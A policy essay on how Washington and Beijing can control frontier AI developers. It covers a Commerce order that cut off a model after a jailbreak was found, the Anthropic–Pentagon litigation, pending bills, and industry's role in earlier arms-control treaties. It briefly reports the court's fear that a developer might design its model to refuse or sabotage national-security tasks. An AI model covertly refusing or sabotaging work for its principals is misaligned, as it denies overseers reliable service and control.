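Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power it claimed. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers but no copy of the model, and Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although the military intelligence rule names particular countries.

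A customer with employees in Canada sued. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency, so these letters are hard to overturn even when they rest on a weak interpretation of the law.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused more of programmers' harmless requests. According to DW, Lutnick also cited the company's agreement to look for security risks. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests.

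A foreign negotiator would learn from this that Washington can act fast. One letter took a leading commercial model offline within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that he had not needed approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

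The power was much less precise. An order about foreigners also cut off Americans, and other models apparently had the same weakness that prompted it. The order was also easy to reverse, since Lutnick could undo his first letter by sending a second.

The bigger problem for an agreement with China is that export law controls who may receive a technology, so it gives officials no obvious way to make a company report a training run or wait 45 days before serving American customers. It would also seem a little strange for the United States to carry out a promise to China under a rule designed to keep technology away from Chinese spies.

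### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Earlier in the year the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had tried and failed to make Anthropic accept its terms. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

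Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use of Claude but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Both restrictions were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

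On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei did not agree, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

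Amodei refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and she struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

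On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had considered much the same fear and found no reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" when the court heard arguments in May, Bloomberg Government reported.

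On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

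The Pentagon has a reasonable point about procurement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it is a weak justification for forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

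A government can clearly hurt a company that refuses its terms, but the US government never got the product it had asked for from Anthropic. It did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to drop its restrictions. Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the state did, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about in arms control. When Trump agreed in Shenzhen nine months later that humans should take part in military decisions, he promised something close to one of the restrictions Anthropic had refused to give up.

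The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Chinese analysts took the dispute as proof that Washington will not let private safety commitments override its security demands. They may conclude that the United States can make its companies comply whenever it cares enough, a conclusion the court record only partly supports.

### Voluntary testing and three bills

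Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for an optional 30 days of early access and lets a developer agree with officials which "trusted partners" should get a new model first. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The framework is voluntary, but officials have shown that they may restrict the distribution of a company's models if it stays out.

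Asking companies to comply seems to work, at least for now. Mayer Brown describes a second developer that released new models in June only to a small group, at the government's request, after giving officials the names of those in the group. The Cairo Review says several AI executives now believe the government expects early access, whether or not any rule requires it.

An American negotiator could fairly tell Beijing that the leading companies are cooperating, which some statutes fail to achieve. But the threat behind the framework rests on a contested reading of export law, and a future president could drop it without anyone's approval. The framework also does not address models that a company trains and uses only internally.

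Three proposals from members of Congress would give the government firmer authority. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could act against a dangerous model, but the United States would have no fixed national standard to offer China in exchange for a Chinese one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This fits the 45-day promise best, because the regulator could withhold approval until the tests were done.

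The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The resident evaluators would also help with the incident channel, because officials might see an accident themselves instead of waiting for the company to report it. But the Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

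None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Trump would also have to sign any bill that passed, unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode a veto. Even if a new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first weeks, most of it would not operate before mid-2028. American negotiators will probably have to rely on voluntary testing for some time.

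### Treaties, warrants and trade secrets

A president cannot bypass Congress by signing a treaty and then citing it to companies. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell roughly fifty Mexicans facing the death penalty that they could contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their cases. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The treaties bound the United States internationally, but Congress had passed no law making the judgment enforceable in American courts, and the president's memorandum could not take the place of one. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its international obligations.

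A president who signed a promise about training runs and then wrote to a developer demanding compliance could end up in Bush's position. Some treaties take effect in American courts without further legislation, but negotiators should not count on it, and only Congress can create criminal penalties. So the government needs implementing legislation, a domestic law that turns an international promise into duties for people and companies.

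The law would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing firm in Idaho whose owner had turned them away. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. A developer that refused to admit inspectors could therefore insist on a warrant. Getting one should not be hard, because a judge can approve a routine inspection under a neutral plan, without evidence of a crime, and Congress could write a fast procedure into the law.

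Inspections could expose AI companies' trade secrets. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses information it had promised to keep confidential. Details of a training method could be worth a great deal, and a company could not make them secret again once a Chinese inspector had learned them. An inspection law should therefore specify exactly what inspectors may see and who pays if a secret leaks.

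Developers might also argue that compulsory safety reports are compelled speech. A federal appeals court accepted a version of that argument in 2024, when the social media company X challenged a California law requiring content moderation reports. A confidential notice of how much computing power a company plans to use is much more factual than those reports and would probably survive a similar challenge.

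### What Beijing can order

China's government has a fuller set of controls, most of which it built for purposes other than frontier safety. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This registration, which lawyers call a filing, works much like a licence because officials test the model and can delay its launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

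Much of the assessment concerns political and other content. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could train an enormous model and use it internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing anything under them. Beijing, like Washington, would probably need a new rule to give notice of training runs.

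The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three full members work, including inside companies. In state-owned enterprises this body discusses major decisions and helps set the firm's direction. In private ones it has the narrower formal job of guiding and supervising the company's compliance with the law and looking after relations with staff. Officials can use it to gather information and pass on their wishes, but it has no vote on the board.

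State shareholdings sometimes give the state a vote on a company's board. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a leading AI developer, and gained one of three board seats. The state usually holds such "golden shares" in the units that run media platforms, which suggests that their main purpose is to control content. City governments have also invested in developers such as Zhipu, but they generally want a return and local jobs, and their interests can differ from the central government's.

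China also controls technology exports. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, two Chinese ministries added content recommendation technology to a list of technologies that need an export licence. This gave Beijing a veto over the sale, which it used as leverage for years. The rule closely resembles the Fable 5 order because both governments turned to export law when they wanted quick control of a company's software, although the Chinese rule was public and lasted.

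Many of the Chinese government's strongest means of influencing AI companies are informal. The Cairo Review lists government purchasing, the allocation of computing power, technical standards and administrative guidance, and calls this "state steering" rather than nationalization. In this account, Beijing has little reason to seize private developers because it can already shape what they do.

Even so, the Chinese government cannot always count on companies to obey. In 2021 regulators reportedly urged the ride-hailing company Didi to delay its share listing in New York, but Didi went ahead. Within days they opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. Most Chinese companies will have learned from this that defying regulators is risky, but the punishment came only after the listing. If an AI developer defied regulators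 in the same way and released a model that China had promised other governments to hold back, China would have broken its promise before it could punish the company.

Governments also cannot produce technical results by ordering them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but the company returned to Nvidia chips after persistent problems. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a developer that answers mainly to bureaucrats may lose its best researchers and fall behind. It adds that Beijing knows this and so has a reason to use its power sparingly.

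Beijing can almost certainly stop a public release at home if its leaders care enough, but it is harder to make a company report honestly on work that officials don't understand. American negotiators who assume Beijing has total control over Chinese companies will read every company's lapse as a deliberate breach by the state. They also have reason to be cautious about informal guidance, because it leaves little for outsiders to check and officials can reverse it with a phone call.

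Set against the promises under discussion, neither government's present powers are complete:

| Promise | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a public release at home | No general federal power | Yes, by delaying registration |
| Cut off foreign users | Yes, but on contested legal grounds | Probably, through export licences or direct pressure |
| Test for cyber and biological risks before release | Voluntary | Assessment centres on content, but officials could add to it |
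| Learn of a training run in advance | No federal duty to report | Not under the 2023 measures; officials could ask |

### From licensing to nationalization

Governments could go much further than either has so far. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move in stages. It would start with reports and evaluations, then attach conditions to training runs and releases. Closer integration would follow, with classified development projects and government priority for chips and power. The government would seize companies outright only if all this failed or a crisis struck, such as a rival's breakthrough or a training run that officials discovered too late. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization", and Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading developers, like the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel.

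An American president could not seize an AI developer without authority from Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because no statute allowed it. Congress could pass such a statute, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners fair compensation.

State custody is attractive for arms control because a government that owned its frontier models could keep a promise about them by giving orders, much as it does with missiles. It might also guard model weights better than a start-up would, and it would have less commercial reason to rush.

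Nationalization would free AI development from commercial pressure, but the government might still race for military reasons, probably with less public debate. It would also remove a check on the government. Whatever the merits of Amodei's two restrictions, only someone outside the government could have refused on those terms. Staff might also leave, and a takeover would disrupt the cloud contracts and customers that pay for the research. The Cairo Review gives most weight to how nationalization would look from abroad. Each government already tends to see the other's oversight of AI companies as preparation for war, and a takeover would seem to confirm that suspicion.

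Moving a model from a commercial data centre to a classified one could also make it harder for others to check whether a promise is being kept, even if the move makes the promise easier to keep. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that states unwilling to open military data centres to inspectors may be just as unwilling to open secret AI research programmes.

Licensing looks like the better option for most of these promises. It would let officials demand reports and stop a release while the models stayed in private hands. The strongest argument against it comes from the Pentagon dispute, in which Lin found that the administration had punished a company for its opinions. A licensing office would make it much easier for a vindictive government to do that. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and quick appeals to a court would reduce the danger but not remove it.

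### Whether governments could lose the power to restrain

Governments could one day agree to ban training above a set amount of computing and to gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Such an agreement would work only while dangerous models need large clusters and governments can find the chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long argued for halting frontier AI, therefore thinks governments may lose this option if they wait.

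Better algorithms undermine the first condition. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a training run that now takes 25,000 chips four months would, after five years, need only about 100 chips for the same time. At the fast end, it would need about seven after two years, which would be much harder for an inspector to find than a building with 25,000.

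A trained model is even harder to contain. A few chips can run a model that may have taken tens of thousands to train. The weights of the largest published models take up about a terabyte, roughly what a good laptop can store, and no one can prove that a company has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before training. A power like Lutnick's, which blocks access to a finished model, works only while the developer holds every copy.

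Barnett classifies the political influence of AI companies as reversible and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. On that view, a government could pass a licensing law late, but by then it might have lost track of the chips and models the law was meant to cover.

Barnett gives no dates or probabilities, and the paper's definition of a dangerous model is very broad, covering any model that someone could modify to help build a more dangerous one. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and treats this as a reason to act early. The same uncertainty would have justified acting at almost any time in the past decade, so it is not enough to determine how much to do now. But the paper's early steps are fairly cheap, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and protecting employees who speak up. A government would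 want most of them anyway for the narrower promises that Washington and Beijing are discussing.

The Fable 5 case offers some support for both sides. Washington stopped a frontier model in an afternoon, so it clearly still has the power to restrain. But when Anthropic checked which other models could find the same vulnerabilities, one that succeeded was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The commerce secretary could not have switched that model off with a letter.

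## Preparing industry: what earlier treaties show

Governments can legally require companies to admit inspectors, but officials still need the companies' engineers to explain what is inside and to warn them which rules won't work. Four earlier treaty efforts involved private industry, with very different results. Chemical manufacturers helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied for it. American drug companies opposed routine inspections under a planned addition to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the plan collapsed in 2001. A missile contractor in Utah tolerated Soviet inspectors at its gate. DuPont resisted limits on its ozone-destroying chemicals for years, then decided to stop making them.

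### How chemical makers came to support inspections

The American chemical industry at first opposed arms control. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, part of the industry made chemical weapons in the First World War and then successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, manufacturers had learned from public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam that military work could badly damage their reputation.

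In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made such weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales, and opposing one would look bad. They also thought they would do better by helping to write a treaty than by having one imposed on them.

Chemical companies worried most about inspection. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard agent in a single step, and satellite images can't show whether a factory is making ink or mustard agent. Inspectors would therefore have to enter private plants, including those of companies that had never made a weapon, and some inspectors would come from countries with competing firms.

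Governments tested industry inspections before agreeing to them. According to the CBW Events archive, Australia gave negotiators in Geneva a paper in June 1986 on a trial inspection in its chemical industry. Other countries later ran their own trials. In the United States, executives from ten large companies met regularly with officials to discuss unresolved issues.

In September 1989 Australia brought the two sides together in Canberra, with about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries. The companies represented there made about 95 per cent of the world's chemicals. They had been divided over inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, but at Canberra they pledged to help achieve a ban. Australia's chief industry delegate said it was the first time the global industry had "made a statement on anything". Afterwards an industry forum met regularly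 in Geneva and helped shape the inspection procedures. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American companies' group, said they had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality".

In June 1991 the American chemical industry association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The associations proposed that every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients be subject to random inspection. Each plant would then have a small chance of a visit, and competitors elsewhere would share the burden.

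The negotiators made some concessions. The US government had liked the proposal at first, but helped to narrow the rules after realising that the proposal would expose sensitive military sites to routine visits. The Office of Technology Assessment found that protecting military secrets had been a much greater problem in the talks than protecting commercial secrets, although American negotiators often talked about commercial secrets.

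### What the companies accepted

The finished treaty bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. Separate lists, called schedules, determine which companies must report their activities and admit inspectors. The thresholds for reporting and inspection are lower for chemicals that are more dangerous and have fewer commercial uses.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a report | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Minimum notice |
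|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams | Any declared facility | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

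The burden on any one company is fairly light. The treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, normally limits a visit to a Schedule 3 plant to 24 hours. It also caps a country's annual visits in the last two categories at three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites gets at most eight visits a year. A country with 1,000 gets at most 20, so each site would be inspected, on average, at most once every 50 years.

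An AI agreement could copy the separation between the ban and the lists by using a compute threshold only to decide who has to report. A company below the threshold would still break the rules if it knowingly helped someone build a biological weapon.

The companies' main protection is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that keep a site's commercial and security secrets safe. A company may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. But the government must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything hidden is unrelated to weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

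British practice is a good example. The UK National Authority (UKNA), which implements the treaty in Britain, explains it to companies in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). Two officials and an adviser from the Porton Down defence laboratory usually accompany the inspectors. If the inspectors want a sample, the plant's own staff take it. The inspectors then check whether the chemicals the plant bought and made match what it used, sold and threw away. British officials make sure the inspectors have erased their hard drives before they leave.

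The guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because a plant that covers everything looks as if it is hiding a violation. It also explains that if a company's records are too poor to check, the inspectors record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member that the United Kingdom is not complying, and the company risks prosecution at home.

Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and UKNA collects information from roughly 350 organisations, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Worldwide, inspectors were visiting 241 industrial sites a year when Diplomat Magazine reported the 3,000th inspection. The treaty also allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, at 12 hours' notice, but UKNA notes that no member has ever done so. Managed access therefore has a good record with companies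 that have little to hide, but nobody knows how well it would work with a suspected cheat.

### The American delay

Article VII of the treaty requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the treaty forbids the state itself, and to back this with criminal penalties that also cover its citizens abroad (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *CWC Text Excerpts*). Each member must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Many members were slow to comply. Fifteen years after the treaty took effect, the OPCW (2012) counted only 88 members, or 47 per cent, whose laws covered all the key areas.

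The United States was also slow to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though its chemical industry supported it. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that Congress would have to approve the treaty and pass the implementing law by July 1994 to meet the planned start date. The Senate did not vote until 24 April 1997, when it approved the treaty by 74 to 26, five days before it took effect (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997).

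Trade gave companies a strong reason to lobby for approval. Three years after the treaty took effect, members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that staying out could cost American chemical companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The Heritage Foundation, which argued against ratification in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, suspected the industry of hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The suspicion had some basis, since the Office of Technology Assessment had also written that the prospect of looser export controls gave the industry a strong incentive to support the treaty.

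To win over senators, the administration agreed that inspectors would need a warrant for any search a business refused to allow. Clinton announced this shortly before the vote.

But the United States still had no law requiring companies to report anything. Congress passed one in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued detailed rules at the end of 1999. The government declared its chemical industry to the OPCW in 2000, although the treaty had given it 30 days. For three years, the United States could not offer inspectors its own commercial plants, even though it had pressed other countries to accept inspections. Companies did not cause the delay. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that dealt with them, had tested draft forms with companies and revised the forms based on their comments.

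The 1998 law gave companies the right to sue the US government if an inspector stole their secrets, which they had wanted. It also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* criticised Congress for tampering with the treaty's verification provisions. The danger was that other governments could claim the same exceptions.

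Federal prosecutors later used the law in a case Congress had probably not foreseen. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend, and she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend burned her thumb, and prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant a law about chemical warfare to cover an ordinary local assault. The other three would have found the law unconstitutional as applied to her.

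Bond's case shows the risk of copying broad treaty language into criminal law. A statute that punished any "harmful use of advanced AI" could have the same problem, because it would cover local fraud and assault, which US states normally handle. Requiring frontier developers to report large training runs would be much safer legally, since they sell their models across the country and Congress has clear power over interstate trade.

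### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement under which countries would declare relevant sites and receive visits.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug companies' main American lobby, accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but opposed routine visits to sites not under suspicion. In a July 1998 position paper, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, PhRMA warned of lost trade secrets, damaged reputations and higher costs that would affect the price of medicines.

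PhRMA had supported arms control a year earlier, when it joined the chemical associations in urging the Senate to approve the chemical treaty, according to the Senate debate published by govinfo. The most likely reason for the difference is what the inspectors would have seen. Chemical inspectors were looking mainly for compounds incidental to a drug company's business. Biological inspectors would have examined the microbes and fermentation tanks it used to make its products, and a few stolen cells could be enough to copy a valuable strain.

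Drug companies also became warier of letting foreign inspectors in after the State Department mishandled a visit in 1994. It had arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana, as part of an exchange meant to settle suspicions about old weapons programmes.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Donald Mahley, its chief negotiator, told the other delegations that the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk. At a news conference that day, published as Mahley's *Transcript* (2001), he denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the US position. The talks collapsed soon afterwards.

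An official would probably deny it whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. There is also a good argument that the industry damaged the protocol indirectly. Companies demanded tighter limits on what inspectors could see, and negotiators weakened the inspections partly to satisfy them. The US government then complained that the inspections were too weak to catch violators.

But the US government had reached that conclusion long before. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004), the first Bush administration blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought international inspectors could not verify compliance. The Clinton administration agreed, but hoped that more openness would still deter cheating. In 2001 a review by several agencies under the second President Bush found 37 serious problems with the draft protocol, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Officials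 also wanted to protect US research into defences against biological attack. That September the New York Times revealed that some of this research was secret and came close to what the convention forbids.

Ward, who later became the US ambassador to the OPCW, thinks the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Every participant had to agree, but Iran and others wanted to dismantle export controls, and Russia wanted to restrict investigations. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes a draft that at one stage ran to more than 300 pages, with thousands of disputed passages. Ward is defending his own government, but the Russian and Iranian proposals he describes were real obstacles.

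European governments also had large drug companies to protect, yet most were ready to accept the compromise text, so commercial secrecy is unlikely to have been the main problem. PhRMA probably made it easier for the US government to reject the protocol, but an administration that wanted it could have offered companies better protection and overruled the remaining objections. Industry experts later worked on ways to monitor company sites in a project for CSIS, a Washington research institute, which suggests that the practical problems may have been solvable.

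In one proposal, Russia wanted to set fixed quantities of germs and toxins and to presume that any site holding less was innocent. Ward suspected that the aim was to shelter an illegal weapons programme. A compute threshold can reasonably exempt training runs below 10^25 operations from reporting, but a government should not agree to treat everything below that line as harmless.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

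The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To check that production had stopped, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for as long as 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where a Soviet state factory still assembled a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile.

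Hercules had to let the inspectors watch its gates day and night, patrol the perimeter and check vehicles large enough to carry a Pershing stage. The inspectors could not enter the buildings, where the company kept making motors for other missiles. The US government had to house them in a nearby suburb, escort them and create an agency to manage the inspections. Hercules could not easily object, because the plant depended on military contracts.

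The American government also had second thoughts about opening private industry to inspection. Early in 1987 its negotiators proposed inspections of suspicious sites almost anywhere. It backed away when the Soviet Union began to accept, partly because Soviet inspectors could then have demanded entry to many American defence plants. The narrower inspection arrangement lasted its full term, until 2001, and Russia took over the Soviet side after 1991.

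A rocket stage is several metres long and has to leave the factory by road or rail, so a guard could learn what he needed by measuring it, without seeing how Hercules made its motors. A trained AI model, however, can be sent out of a building over a cable. Also, no leading AI developer depends on military contracts as the Hercules plant did.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases for refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, called the science unproven but promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It spent years looking for substitutes, then cut back the search around 1980 as the threat of further American regulation receded. Producers and users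 of CFCs formed an alliance to oppose new rules.

In September 1986 that alliance supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production, as did DuPont. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would roughly halve production and use by the end of the century. DuPont still refused to give up CFCs altogether. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

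Historians disagree about why DuPont supported international controls on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in the 1997 article "There's Money in the Air", stress profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and a worldwide ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. Others emphasise regulation. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it act, and American companies feared strict rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape. DuPont said it was responding to the scientific evidence.

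These explanations fit different moments. Fear of one-sided American rules probably explains more of the first change, because the science was still disputed in 1986. DuPont's costs and competitors were much the same on 24 March 1988 as on 4 March, but the evidence had changed, and the company had long promised to act on such evidence. The prospect of substitutes made both decisions affordable, but it cannot explain their timing, and DuPont did not yet have replacements ready for most uses. It also helped that CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue.

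Industry's help became more useful after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Engineers from companies that made or used CFCs joined official panels that told governments which uses they could end and how soon. Governments tightened the limits several times on that advice, and agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. Developing countries got an extra ten years and a fund to help with the cost. The treaty also banned CFC imports from countries that stayed outside it, so a producer could not move to one of them and keep selling to its old customers.

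### How far the same conditions hold for AI

In the four cases, companies helped most when the restricted product mattered little to their profits, their rivals faced the same rules, their secrets were reasonably safe, and countries that stayed out of the treaty lost trade. Four cases are too few to show exactly which conditions matter, and the chemical and biological treaties differed in several ways.

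Profit is the most obvious difficulty for AI. Chemical companies had already stopped making the weapons that the treaty banned, and DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a giant. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from access to their models, so a limit on training or release would restrict their main business. (Google and Microsoft can rely on other income, and might accept a delay more easily, especially one that hurt a smaller competitor.)

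How readily a developer will accept a commitment depends a lot on what it covers. A developer loses few customers by making its models refuse to help with nerve agents, or by telling the government about a serious accident. Here a frontier developer is in much the same position as a chemical manufacturer that never wanted to sell sarin. Holding back a new model for 45 days is much more expensive. A cap on computing power would be harder still to accept, and developers have no obvious equivalent of the new refrigerants that DuPont could sell instead.

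Equal treatment of rivals is easier to arrange within one country than between two. The chemical companies cared enough about equal treatment to request more inspections in 1991. An American law on AI testing could bind every large developer, whereas voluntary testing puts the most cooperative company at a disadvantage, so some developers may prefer a law. An agreement with China that set the same rules for both countries would reassure them less, because they could not easily check whether their Chinese rivals were complying.

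Large companies may also like rules that are harder on small ones. The Office of Technology Assessment expected chemical reporting to add only a little paperwork for big firms but proportionately more for small ones. Officials who consult only the leading AI laboratories could easily get a threshold that suits those laboratories, so they should consult newer developers too.

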